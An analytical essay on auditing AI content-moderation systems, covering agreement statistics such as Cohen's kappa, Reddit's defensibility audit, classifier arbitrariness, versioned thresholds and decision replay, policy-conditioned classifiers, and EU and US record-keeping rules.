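Cohen's kappa, which Chance and Chang used to test classifiers on reclaimed slurs, corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach if each kept flagging at the same rate but picked posts at random:

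κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Each judge flags 2.5% of posts, so by chance they would both flag 0.025 × 0.025 of them and both clear 0.975 × 0.975, which makes p_e about 0.951. Kappa is then (0.970 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or 0.38 using unrounded values. This means the judges achieved 38% of the possible improvement over chance. For the absent reviewer, kappa is 0.

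Kappa can mislead too, because it depends on how common flagged posts are. If the judges had both flagged 485 posts, both cleared 485 and again split on 30, agreement would still be 97%, but kappa would be 0.94. A platform can therefore raise its kappa by filling the sample with obvious violations. Kappa also doesn't measure whether either judge is right, and two judges with the same prejudice can score 1. It is safest to publish the four counts along with kappa.

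In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) compares how 863 registered users judged ten uncivil comments from AOL's news pages with the decisions of the AI system and professional moderators at OpenWeb, which runs the comment sections. Users agreed with the AI system in 64.67% of their decisions and with the professionals in 54.31%. The kappas were only 0.189 and 0.086, because chance alone would have produced 56% and 50% agreement.

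The AI system and the professionals disagreed on four of the ten comments, including both examples of hate speech. Some of these disagreements were part of the normal process rather than contradictions, because when the AI system chose "publish", the comment went online and also to a moderator, who could remove it after checking. A log should distinguish a final decision from a choice of where to send a post next.

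The users' reasons show why the log should include both judges' codes. In 38% of decisions to publish, users said the comment wasn't toxic, and in another 35% they said it was toxic but not enough to justify removal. Users in the second group may have seen the same insult as the professionals but set a different threshold for removal. When users removed a comment and picked one of the five standard categories, their choice matched the comment's assigned category only 61% of the time. Ten comments are too few to show which categories cause the most disagreement.

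### Reddit's defensibility study

Agreement rates and kappa count every disagreement between model and reviewer as a failure, even when a rule allows either decision. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (April 2026), Reddit employees O'Herlihy and Català propose testing instead whether the written rules can justify a model's decision, including when a moderator decided otherwise. They audited more than 193,000 decisions offline, without affecting any real posts.

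The auditor is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It receives the content, Reddit's rules, the community's own rules and precedents, and a proposed decision to remove or approve. It has to reason through the case, cite a rule, and say whether the same rules could also support the opposite decision. It then puts the decision into one of three levels:

- Robustly defensible: a rule directly and unambiguously authorises the decision.
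- Plausibly defensible: the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it.
- Indefensible: no rule authorises it, or the reasoning relies on something the rules don't contain.

The defensibility index is the share of decisions in the first two levels. The ambiguity index is the share for which the auditor says the opposite decision could also be justified.

| | Random sample | Balanced sample |
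|---|---|---|
| Decisions audited | 26,902 | 19,899 |
| F1 against moderators' decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity index | 18.3% | 24.9% |

The random sample represents normal traffic in 398 communities, while the balanced one deliberately contains more contested cases. In the balanced sample, the model and the moderators disagreed 6,760 times. The auditor judged 5,449 of the model's decisions in these cases (80.6%) consistent with the rules and classified the other 1,311 as model errors. O'Herlihy and Català divide the 5,449 into cases where both decisions were defensible and cases where the moderator had enforced an unwritten norm, but don't give a count for each.

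The audit also found failures that would not appear in a disagreement log. If 12.7% of the balanced sample was indefensible, that is about 2,500 decisions, and only 1,311 of them were disagreements. In the other 1,200 or so, the model and the moderator had agreed on a decision that the auditor couldn't derive from the rules.

In a separate experiment, the auditor judged the same 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit three times, first with only the headings of the community's rules, then with short descriptions, and finally with the full text, including examples and exceptions. The ambiguity index fell from 18.2% to 8.8% and then to 7.4%, while the defensibility index rose only from 97.4% to 98.1%. Many cases may therefore be hard to judge only because the judge has seen too little of the rule.

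### How far the defensibility figures can be trusted

The study's central result is the gap of 46.6 points between F1 and defensibility, but F1 ignores posts that both judges cleared, whereas the defensibility index gives credit for them. In the example with 1,000 posts, F1 is 0.40 and agreement is 97%, so a gap of 57 points appears without any auditor. Comparing defensibility with plain agreement is fairer. The model and the moderators disagreed on 6,760 of 19,899 decisions in the balanced sample, which means they agreed 66% of the time, so counting defensible decisions as correct adds 21 points instead of 33.

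"Plausibly defensible" is also a low standard. In about 60% of the cases at that level, the auditor thought the rules could support the opposite decision too. A model that chose at random in those cases would pass every time, even if it removed one of two identical posts and kept the other. The standard also favours a lenient model, because approvals are especially easy to defend. The auditor only has to find no violation, whereas a removal needs a rule that authorises it. The study's central evidence is about false negatives, which are posts that moderators removed and the model would have approved. The auditor found about 80% of those approvals defensible.

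Using a second model as judge may be circular. According to an appendix, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both classifier and auditor when the researchers calibrated their method on the balanced sample, so the auditor could share the classifier's blind spots. Its verdicts were also unstable in hard cases. The researchers repeated the audit 1,000 times for each of 100 contested decisions, half chosen because they were known to flip. For 44 of them, the auditor's verdict was "indefensible" in more than 10% but less than 90% of the runs.

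O'Herlihy and Català offer four replies to the charge of circularity. One is that the defensibility index would be low if the auditor simply preferred the classifier's decisions. That seems backwards, since such a preference would make the index high. Another is that ambiguous cases also had less stable scores, but both signals come from the same auditor, so they aren't independent.

The AskReddit experiment is better evidence, because an auditor that ignored the rules would have given the same results with all three versions. It shows that the auditor responds to the text, though not that it reads it correctly. A comparison with people addresses this question most directly. When 121 respondents rated 30 cases, their ratings correlated with the auditor's at 0.66. That is a respectable correlation, but 30 cases are very few for a study of this size, and people could rank the cases in a similar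 order while passing far fewer of them.

In the study's own adversarial test, the defences missed false or misleading grounds more often than reversed decisions. The test mixed 800 ordinary cases with 123 in which the decision had been reversed and 77 with false or misleading grounds. A second check compared the cited rule with the actual text. The defences caught 115 of the 123 reversals. For the other 77 cases, the paper's text reports 54 caught, but its table lists 38 caught and 39 escaped, so the escape rate is either 30% or 51%.

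All 39 listed escapes cited real rules and stretched them, usually rules about subjective matters. Each approved something that should have been removed. The paper concedes that its method can't distinguish these from genuinely plausible readings. The escapes have the same form as the false negatives that the auditor found defensible, so some of the 5,449 may be stretched readings too.

The index could also become a target. The researchers propose a "governance gate" that would allow automated enforcement only in communities with at least 90% defensibility and at most 15% ambiguity. The gate would cover 78.6% of decisions. They report that it cuts risk by 64.9%, but the indefensible rate falls by only 52%, from 5.66% to 2.72%. The rest of the reported reduction probably comes from automating fewer decisions.

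If a company wanted more communities to pass, it could replace a rule against harassment with a list of banned words. Every decision would be easy to derive, and ambiguity would almost disappear. A rule that bans any comment containing "tren" makes it robustly defensible to remove a comment containing "entrenched". Neither index measures harm, and a moderator who enforces an unwritten norm may be responding to a harm that the rule's writers overlooked.

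The 80.6% figure depends too much on one lenient auditor to be used as an estimate of how many disagreements are harmless, but the study still gives good reason not to treat every disagreement as a model error.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Some disagreements come from random variation in how the classifier was trained, rather than from the rule or the post. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to that of a published model. On 34% of the test items, at least two of the 35 assigned opposite labels.

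That figure grows with the number of versions, because an item counts if just one of the 35 disagrees with the rest. On average, two versions disagreed on 8.3% of items. The versions disagreed more on items that had divided human annotators, but they sometimes disagreed where the annotators had been unanimous. The classifiers are old, and several of the datasets were designed to be difficult, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current models would disagree on ordinary posts.

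The experiment still matters for reading a disagreement log. If a platform retrains its classifier and the new version disagrees with the old one on 8% of difficult items, the new version may be no better, and the people who wrote those posts may have gained or lost because of the choice of random seed. Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin. A single model's log can't reveal such cases, since each decision looks as firm as any other. Running several versions on the same posts can reveal them, and the posts on which the versions disagree are good candidates for human review.

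It is less clear that another model should settle the disagreements. Alipour and colleagues gave six language models a comment, the community's description and its rules, and compared their answers with the moderators' final action. The best model, Llama 70B, had an F1 (averaged over approvals and removals) of 0.61 where human moderators hadn't disagreed and 0.59 where a human had overruled a bot. For disputes between humans, it scored about 0.51, roughly what guessing would score. Stronger models may do better, and these models didn't see the conversation around the comment. The final action is also an imperfect standard, because the moderators who reversed a colleague had served only 51 days longer on average.

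### Sorting the disagreements

Before investigating what caused the disagreements, a team should set aside entries that aren't real disagreements. In some, the model and reviewer used different policy versions or saw different edits of the post. In others, a moderator reinstated a whole thread. Two new reviewers then judge a random sample of the rest blind, with access to the full rule and the context. Each gives a decision, cites a rule, and says separately whether the result serves the rule's purpose.

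| What the new reviewers say | Likely cause | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Both side with the original reviewer and cite the same rule | Model error | Training data, instructions or threshold |
| Both side with the model and cite the same rule | Reviewer error | Reviewers' training or workload |
| They split, or cite different rules | Unclear rule | Wording and examples |
| They agree on what the rule requires, but think the result defeats its purpose | Outdated rule | The rule itself |

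A single split doesn't prove that a rule is unclear. If two reviewers each misjudge 10% of posts under a clear rule, and their mistakes are independent, they will split on 18% of posts. Before rewriting any rules, the team should look for those with a much higher split rate and check whether the original reviewers had seen the full text.

Outdated rules are the hardest to find this way, because everyone may apply them identically. If a rule bans a slur that the targeted group has since reclaimed, the model and the reviewer may both remove a friendly greeting that uses it, and the log will show no disagreement. The team should therefore put some agreements through the same procedure. Almost half of the indefensible decisions in the Reddit audit were agreements, which is another reason to do so.

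Some trends in the sorted log suggest that users are gaming the classifier. The clearest is a rise in posts that the model clears and blind reviewers flag, with no matching rise in posts that the model flags and reviewers clear. If the posts the model cleared cluster just below the threshold or share a new spelling, people have probably learned what the classifier responds to. New slang can produce the same trend even when nobody is trying to evade enforcement, so somebody has to read the posts.

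Other trends suggest that the organisation is improving its figures without improving the model. Suppose agreement rises from 90% to 96% among reviewers who see the score but stays at 88% among those who don't. The reviewers who see the score have become more deferential, perhaps because managers reward speed or agreement, and the model is no better. If overall agreement rises while kappa stays flat within each type of violation, the sample may contain more easy spam. A team can also hide model errors by filing them under "unclear rule". The share of cases with that label then rises, although blind reviewers disagree with each other no more often than before.

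A team can test directly whether reviewers defer to the model's score by borrowing the design of the experiment with teachers. The team puts posts with settled answers back into the review queue, shows a deliberately wrong score next to some of them, and counts how often reviewers go along with it. The real decisions on those posts already stand, so the test doesn't cause any post to be removed.

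## Versioned thresholds and replayed decisions

Sorting disagreements explains decisions on individual posts, but a safety team also has to explain changes in its totals. Suppose the platform in the running example removed 8,980 posts a day in spring and 12,300 in autumn, a rise of 37%. People may have posted more abuse, or the platform may have changed its classifier or threshold. Engineers can separate these causes if they recorded the settings used for each decision and can run the old posts through the system again.

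### What to version

A threshold is a point on one model's scale, so it means nothing without the model version. Suppose a retrained model returns the square of the old model's score. It still ranks every post in the same order, but a post that used to score 0.90 now scores 0.81. If the threshold stays at 0.90, the platform removes only the posts that the old model would have scored at about 0.95 or more. To keep removing the same posts, it would have to lower the threshold to 0.81.

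A log of thresholds alone would mislead in both cases. If the platform left the threshold at 0.90, the log would show no change even though enforcement had loosened. Lowering it to 0.81 would keep every decision the same, but the change would look like a crackdown in the log. Sites with a fixed Perspective threshold had this problem whenever Jigsaw retrained the model without telling them.

Several other parts of the system can change decisions or the way they are counted:

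| Part | What an unrecorded change can do |
|---|---|
| Model | The same post gets a different score |
| Threshold | The same score leads to a different action |
| Policy text | Reviewers, and models that read the policy, apply a different rule |
| Prompt | A language model answers differently although the policy is the same |
| Features (the inputs a model uses) | If account age switches from days to months, a year-old account looks 12 days old |
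| Reason-code list | The same removal gets a different code, so the total for a category jumps |

The platform should store the model and threshold versions with each decision, because a dated change log isn't precise enough. Companies often introduce a new model gradually, so different models may score two identical posts on the same afternoon. Each version name also has to refer to something nobody can edit later, which rules out names like "latest".

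### Exact replay, changed replay and shadow mode

In an exact replay, engineers run a past post through the settings that applied at the time. The stored model should again score the still from the war film at 0.86, and a threshold of 0.80 should again lead to removal. If the result differs, the record may be missing something that affected the decision, someone may have changed the record, or the model may not give the same answer every time. Exact replay helps with appeals and investigations of particular failures.

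Engineers can also replay old posts to find out what a new threshold or model would have done last month. If they stored the scores, they can test a new threshold by counting the posts that scored above it, without running any model. A new model has to score the posts itself, and it should receive only the information available at the time of the original decision. A post may have had 2 user reports when the classifier scored it and 60 a week later. A replay that used the 60 reports would make the new model look much better than it would be in practice.

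Shadow mode avoids that mistake because the new model runs on live posts alongside the current one and logs its decisions without acting on them. It also reveals practical problems, such as slow responses or missing inputs, that a replay can miss. If the new model would remove a post that the current system leaves up, the platform can see how many people view the post and whether anyone reports it. But the platform can't observe this for posts that the current system removes and the new model would leave up. Shadow mode is therefore better at revealing the new model's false alarms than its misses, unless reviewers label a sample of both groups.

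### Splitting a rise in removals

To explain the rise from 8,980 to 12,300, engineers start with the spring posts and spring settings and change one thing at a time. (These figures are invented too.)

| Posts | Threshold | Model | Removals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Old | Old | 8,980 |
| Spring | New | Old | 11,000 |
| Spring | New | New | 9,500 |
| Autumn | New | New | 12,300 |

The new threshold added 2,020 removals, the new model reduced them by 1,500, and the change in traffic added 2,800, for a net increase of 3,320.

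The split depends on the order of the changes. Suppose the new model with the old threshold would have removed 7,800 of the spring posts. If engineers change the model first, removals fall by 1,180 instead of 1,500, and the threshold change then adds 1,700 instead of 2,020. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the effect of moving a threshold depends on how many posts the model scores between the old and new values.

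Averaging the two orders attributes 1,860 to the threshold and −1,340 to the model, by the same logic as Shapley attribution in credit notices. Traffic could also come first or second, which makes six possible orders. Averaging over all six orders requires the totals for eight combinations of posts, threshold and model. The platform has two of these totals in its records and must replay decisions to get the other six, in some cases by scoring the autumn posts with the old model. A platform that publishes only one order can pick the most flattering, so it should fix the order in advance or publish the range.

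"Traffic" also combines several causes. If people wrote 10% more posts of the same kinds, that would account for 950 of the 2,800 extra removals. The other 1,850 would come from changes in what people posted, perhaps because of a war, a spam campaign or the new settings.

The totals don't show whether any of these changes reduced harm. The new model's net change of −1,500 removals a day could mean it stopped removing 4,000 posts and started removing 2,500 others. Suppose reviewers label a sample of each group and find that 10% of the dropped posts are harmful and 60% of the added ones. The new model then catches 1,100 more harmful posts a day and removes 2,600 fewer harmless ones. If the shares were 90% and 40%, the same net change would mean catching 2,600 fewer harmful posts and removing 1,100 more harmless ones. Replay still helps reviewers by identifying the 6,500 posts on which the two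 models differ.

### Meta's system for classifying data

In June 2026 Meta described in detail a classifier designed for replay. It labels data assets, such as database columns and log entries, instead of posts. A column called "age" might contain people's ages, which need privacy protection, or how long to keep a temporary file, which doesn't. A wrong label can leave personal data unprotected or impose pointless restrictions on everything that uses the column.

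Fixed, versioned rules decide about 85% of cases within milliseconds. A language model handles the remaining 15%, which are new or ambiguous. The model takes seconds and uses roughly 400 times as much computation per case, so by these figures it accounts for almost 99% of the total. Both routes produce the same kind of record, with a category, a confidence score, a trace of the evidence, the rule that matched (if any), and the versions of the context, rules and prompt.

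Meta hides some fields from the language model because the model could, for example, copy a column's existing privacy label instead of weighing the evidence. The system also keeps hidden fields out of the rules it learns automatically, so that the old label can't return through a rule. A bug in the masking once caused rules to fail without an error message and pass their cases to the language model, so the share of cases decided by rules seemed to have stopped growing even though engineers were adding more rules.

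In one review, staff reconstructed a past decision from its stored trace and versions without running the language model again. This takes less compute than an exact replay and avoids the risk that the model gives a different answer. But it is a weaker test, because a language model's stored account of its evidence may not match what determined its answer, whereas rerunning a fixed rule checks that the rule produces the recorded result.

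To check quality, Meta gives sampled cases to a larger language model with three prompts. The model classifies the asset directly under the first, criticises the evidence before classifying under the second, and uses only metadata such as ownership under the third. The system takes the majority answer for each case and calculates Cohen's kappa between these answers and either human-reviewed labels or the classifier's output. Depending on the result, it continues, widens the audit, freezes changes after two or more rounds of decline, or stops and requests human help.

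The company calls the three evaluations independent, but they use the same model and could all make the same mistake. The reviewed human labels are a stronger safeguard. In one case, engineers scored a series of changes against the model's own earlier labels, and the classifier seemed to improve. When they used the human labels instead, they found it had moved away from the policy's intent. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, and the engineers could see it only because they had kept labels the model couldn't influence.

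The system also proposes new rules from patterns in the language model's work. A simple rule may be based on only two assets, so the later checks matter more than the proposal. Engineers test each candidate against reviewed labels, run it in shadow mode and promote it only if it passes. A person must approve any rule that could reduce protection. One broad rule let the system decide more cases automatically, but it missed more assets in a sensitive category in shadow mode, so Meta narrowed it before using it.

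The account is good evidence that a large company can run such a system, but it includes no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the labels are. Moderation would also be a harder test. Fixed rules always give the same result for the same input, which makes them easy to replay but also lets a spammer who works one out evade it reliably.

### When editing the policy changes the classifier

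Some moderation models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, take the policy as an input, so changing the policy text changes the classifier even though the model file is identical. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on contradictory policies, so that the same post was a violation under one and acceptable under another. To succeed, the model had to follow the policy it was given rather than learn what hate speech usually looks like.

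CoPE outputs only 1 or 0, so a platform that wants stricter enforcement edits the policy, perhaps by adding a protected group, instead of lowering a threshold. The edit is easier to understand than a change from 0.90 to 0.85, but its effect is harder to predict.

Rewording a policy can change results even when the meaning stays the same. To find ambiguities in their draft policies, Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model reword each one, used another AI tool to label the same posts under both versions, and looked at the mismatches. They revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. At exactly 0.9, if each version flags 100 posts, they have 90 in common. Each version then flags ten posts that the other doesn't, although both are supposed to express the same rule. An editor who tidies up a policy may therefore change real decisions, so the record should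 contain the exact text instead of a title and a year.

CoPE scored an F1 of 0.91 on its creators' own hate speech test, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o. Both scored 0.84 on an outside dataset. CoPE scored lower on harassment, at 0.73, and the tests covered only English.

A policy can also be expressed as a library of decided cases. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. A frozen model first turns each post into a structured summary that keeps the riskiest phrases. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases among about 40,000. Each case has a label and its own similarity threshold, and it votes for its label only if the post meets that threshold. The post gets the label with the most votes. If no case votes, the post goes to a person.

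To change the policy, the platform relabels cases instead of retraining the model. Suppose seven cases are similar enough to vote on a post, four for "mid-risk" and three for "safe". If somebody relabels one of the four as "safe", the post becomes safe by four votes to three. The post, the model and the thresholds haven't changed, so to replay the original decision, engineers need a copy of the case library from the day it was made. They also need to know which model measured similarity, because each case's threshold depends on that model, just as a removal threshold depends on a classifier.

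Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, set aside 5,000 for testing, and used a policy change that altered the correct label of 10,000 of the 50,000. Their method's average precision and recall fell only slightly, from 84.6% and 83.9% to 82.9% and 82.8%, while those of a conventionally fine-tuned model fell from 77.2% and 76.6% to 65.1% and 65.6%. The method adapts well once the new labels exist. But if the changed labels were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases in its library needed a new one. The method therefore still needs much of the human labelling that retraining would require, although the paper calls it "training-free".

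A platform can test an edit to its policy text or case library before the edit takes effect by replaying last month's posts under the old and new versions. It then gives reviewers the posts whose results differ. This full comparison matters more for edits to the policy text, which can affect any post. When the edit is to one case, reviewers know roughly where to look because it mostly affects posts that resemble that case.

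### Ten questions for a decision record

A record can contain every version number and still leave out what a later reader needs. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) considers a decision record sufficient if it is true and lets a reader explain the decision, see how far the result applies, work the decision out again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses and applies them to the form that platforms fill in for the EU's public database of moderation decisions. The form has fields that answer four of the questions in full and two in part, but no field for the other four.

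| Question | EU form | Real statements with a full answer (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| What was claimed, and by whom? | In part | 7 |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | No field | 0 |
| What material was the decision based on? | In full | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | In full | 25 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | In full | 7 |
| What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | In full | 25 |
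| What does the result not establish? | In part | 0 |
| What must stay true for the result to hold? | No field | 1 |
| Can someone work the decision out again, and which parts can't they repeat? | No field | 0 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | No field | 0 |

The last column covers one published statement from each of 25 platforms. Eighteen of the statements had no text explaining why the item fell under the rule, although the form has a field for this. One platform wrote "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, so the counts are a rough guide. Under a stricter reading, each count of 7 falls to 1. The missing information on how to challenge a decision is also less serious than it looks, because the law requires platforms to give it directly to the affected user.

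Brandes also tested what software can check, using 164 records with planted defects. The basic test, which confirms that a record has the required structure, rejected only the 51 records that were missing a required section. It accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Three further checks caught the remaining defects, which isn't surprising, since Brandes designed both the checks and the defects.

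In an invented case, three people labelled an item for a dataset and one disagreed. Brandes rewrote the record to make the decision look unanimous, and the false record passed all four checks. No check of the record alone can detect such a change, because a true record could look exactly the same. Someone would have to compare the record with a source the decision-maker didn't write, such as the labelling software's log.

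A second invented record accurately described a wrong decision. The rule covered changes made to a medical trial after patient enrollment began, but the system had applied it to an earlier change. The record passed every check, but it included both dates, so a reader who applied the written rule would find the mistake. An exact replay would not find it because the software would again fail to compare the dates.

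If auditors reward complete records, organisations will fill in the fields, but the entries may be as uninformative as "VIDE". Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some respondents described colleagues falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. A platform could make such changes detectable by publishing a daily cryptographic fingerprint of its records, which would no longer match if anyone edited them. The fingerprint would not expose records that were false from the start, but an auditor could catch some of those by comparing them with the notices that users received.

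### What record-keeping rules require

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists the purposes of these logs, including identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, which must record the time of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness also count as high-risk, so the logging requirement applies to lenders too. But Article 12 doesn't specifically require lenders to record the score, threshold and model version behind a refusal.

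Businesses that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page includes an exception where other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law requires.

None of this applies yet. The July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in use by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore have a reason to keep an old model, but changing its threshold would bring it under the rules if that counts as a significant change.

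US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. They also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls an inventory of models common practice and good documentation helpful. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards, though regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance discusses documentation of models, so a bank could follow it closely and still be unable to replay an individual refusal.

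The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. It also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a bank built a system like Meta's, with fixed rules for most cases and a language model for the rest, both parts might fall outside the guidance. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the regulators planned to ask for public input on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

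### The limits of replay

Replaying a decision shows only whether the software is consistent. The Reddit bot that wrongly removed a comment containing "entrenched" would remove it again, matching the original decision perfectly. To find out whether a decision was right, somebody has to judge the post afresh, and random audits remain the best source of such judgements.

Replay also depends on what the platform has kept.

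| What the platform still has | What it can replay |
|---|---|
| Scores only | The same model with a different threshold |
| Feature values | Any threshold, with any available model that uses the same features |
| Posts and their context, but not the old model | New models and policies, but not the original scoring |
| Posts, their context and the old model | The original decision and changed versions of it |

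Privacy law and users' own deletions remove some of this material, usually unevenly. Suppose that by autumn 30% of the posts that the platform removed in spring have been erased. Replaying the old settings would then remove only 6,286 of the original 8,980 posts. A new model that removes 7,000 of the surviving posts would look more lenient than the historical figure, but it would be stricter than the old settings. Engineers should compare two replays of the same surviving posts, though the erased posts may have been different in kind.

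When a provider withdraws a hosted model, its customers can no longer score old posts with it. After Perspective closes, a site with stored scores can still test a different threshold, but it cannot check how the model would have scored an edited comment. A platform that runs an openly published model, such as CoPE, can avoid this by keeping its own copy.

A language model's output can also vary between runs. Lu and colleagues had several models summarise another 5,000 posts, each five times with the same prompt, and checked whether every summary of a post led to the same five most similar cases. With GPT-6.1-sol, the cases changed for 11.6% of the safe posts and 7.6% of the others. With Qwen-3.8-Max, they changed for 22.6% and 17.5%. The researchers' own model, NoteCap, led to the same cases every time. A different set of cases doesn't always change the decision, and average precision and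 recall hardly changed. A platform may therefore be able to reproduce a monthly total closely but not the decision on a particular post. If an exact replay fails, engineers should repeat it several times before suspecting that someone has altered the record.

The most serious limit of replay is that people would have written different posts under different rules. Suppose nobody has yet adapted to the classifier, and the platform replays yesterday's posts with a threshold of 0.85 instead of 0.90. The replay adds the 1,985 posts that scored between those values and predicts 10,965 removals. But in the earlier model of strategic users, everyone in that range rewrites their post to get under 0.85, and removals stay at 8,980. Only some people would actually adapt, so the total would probably fall between the two.

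Users' reactions to a new threshold also affect the decomposition of the rise in removals. Replaying the spring posts measures the threshold's effect as if nobody had reacted, so any reaction is counted as a change in traffic. Shadow mode doesn't solve this, because users have no reason to react to a threshold that removes nothing. The platform would have to apply the new threshold to a random group of users and audit what they post. Even that may understate the eventual reaction, since people in the group need time to notice the change and copy each other's ways of disguising posts.
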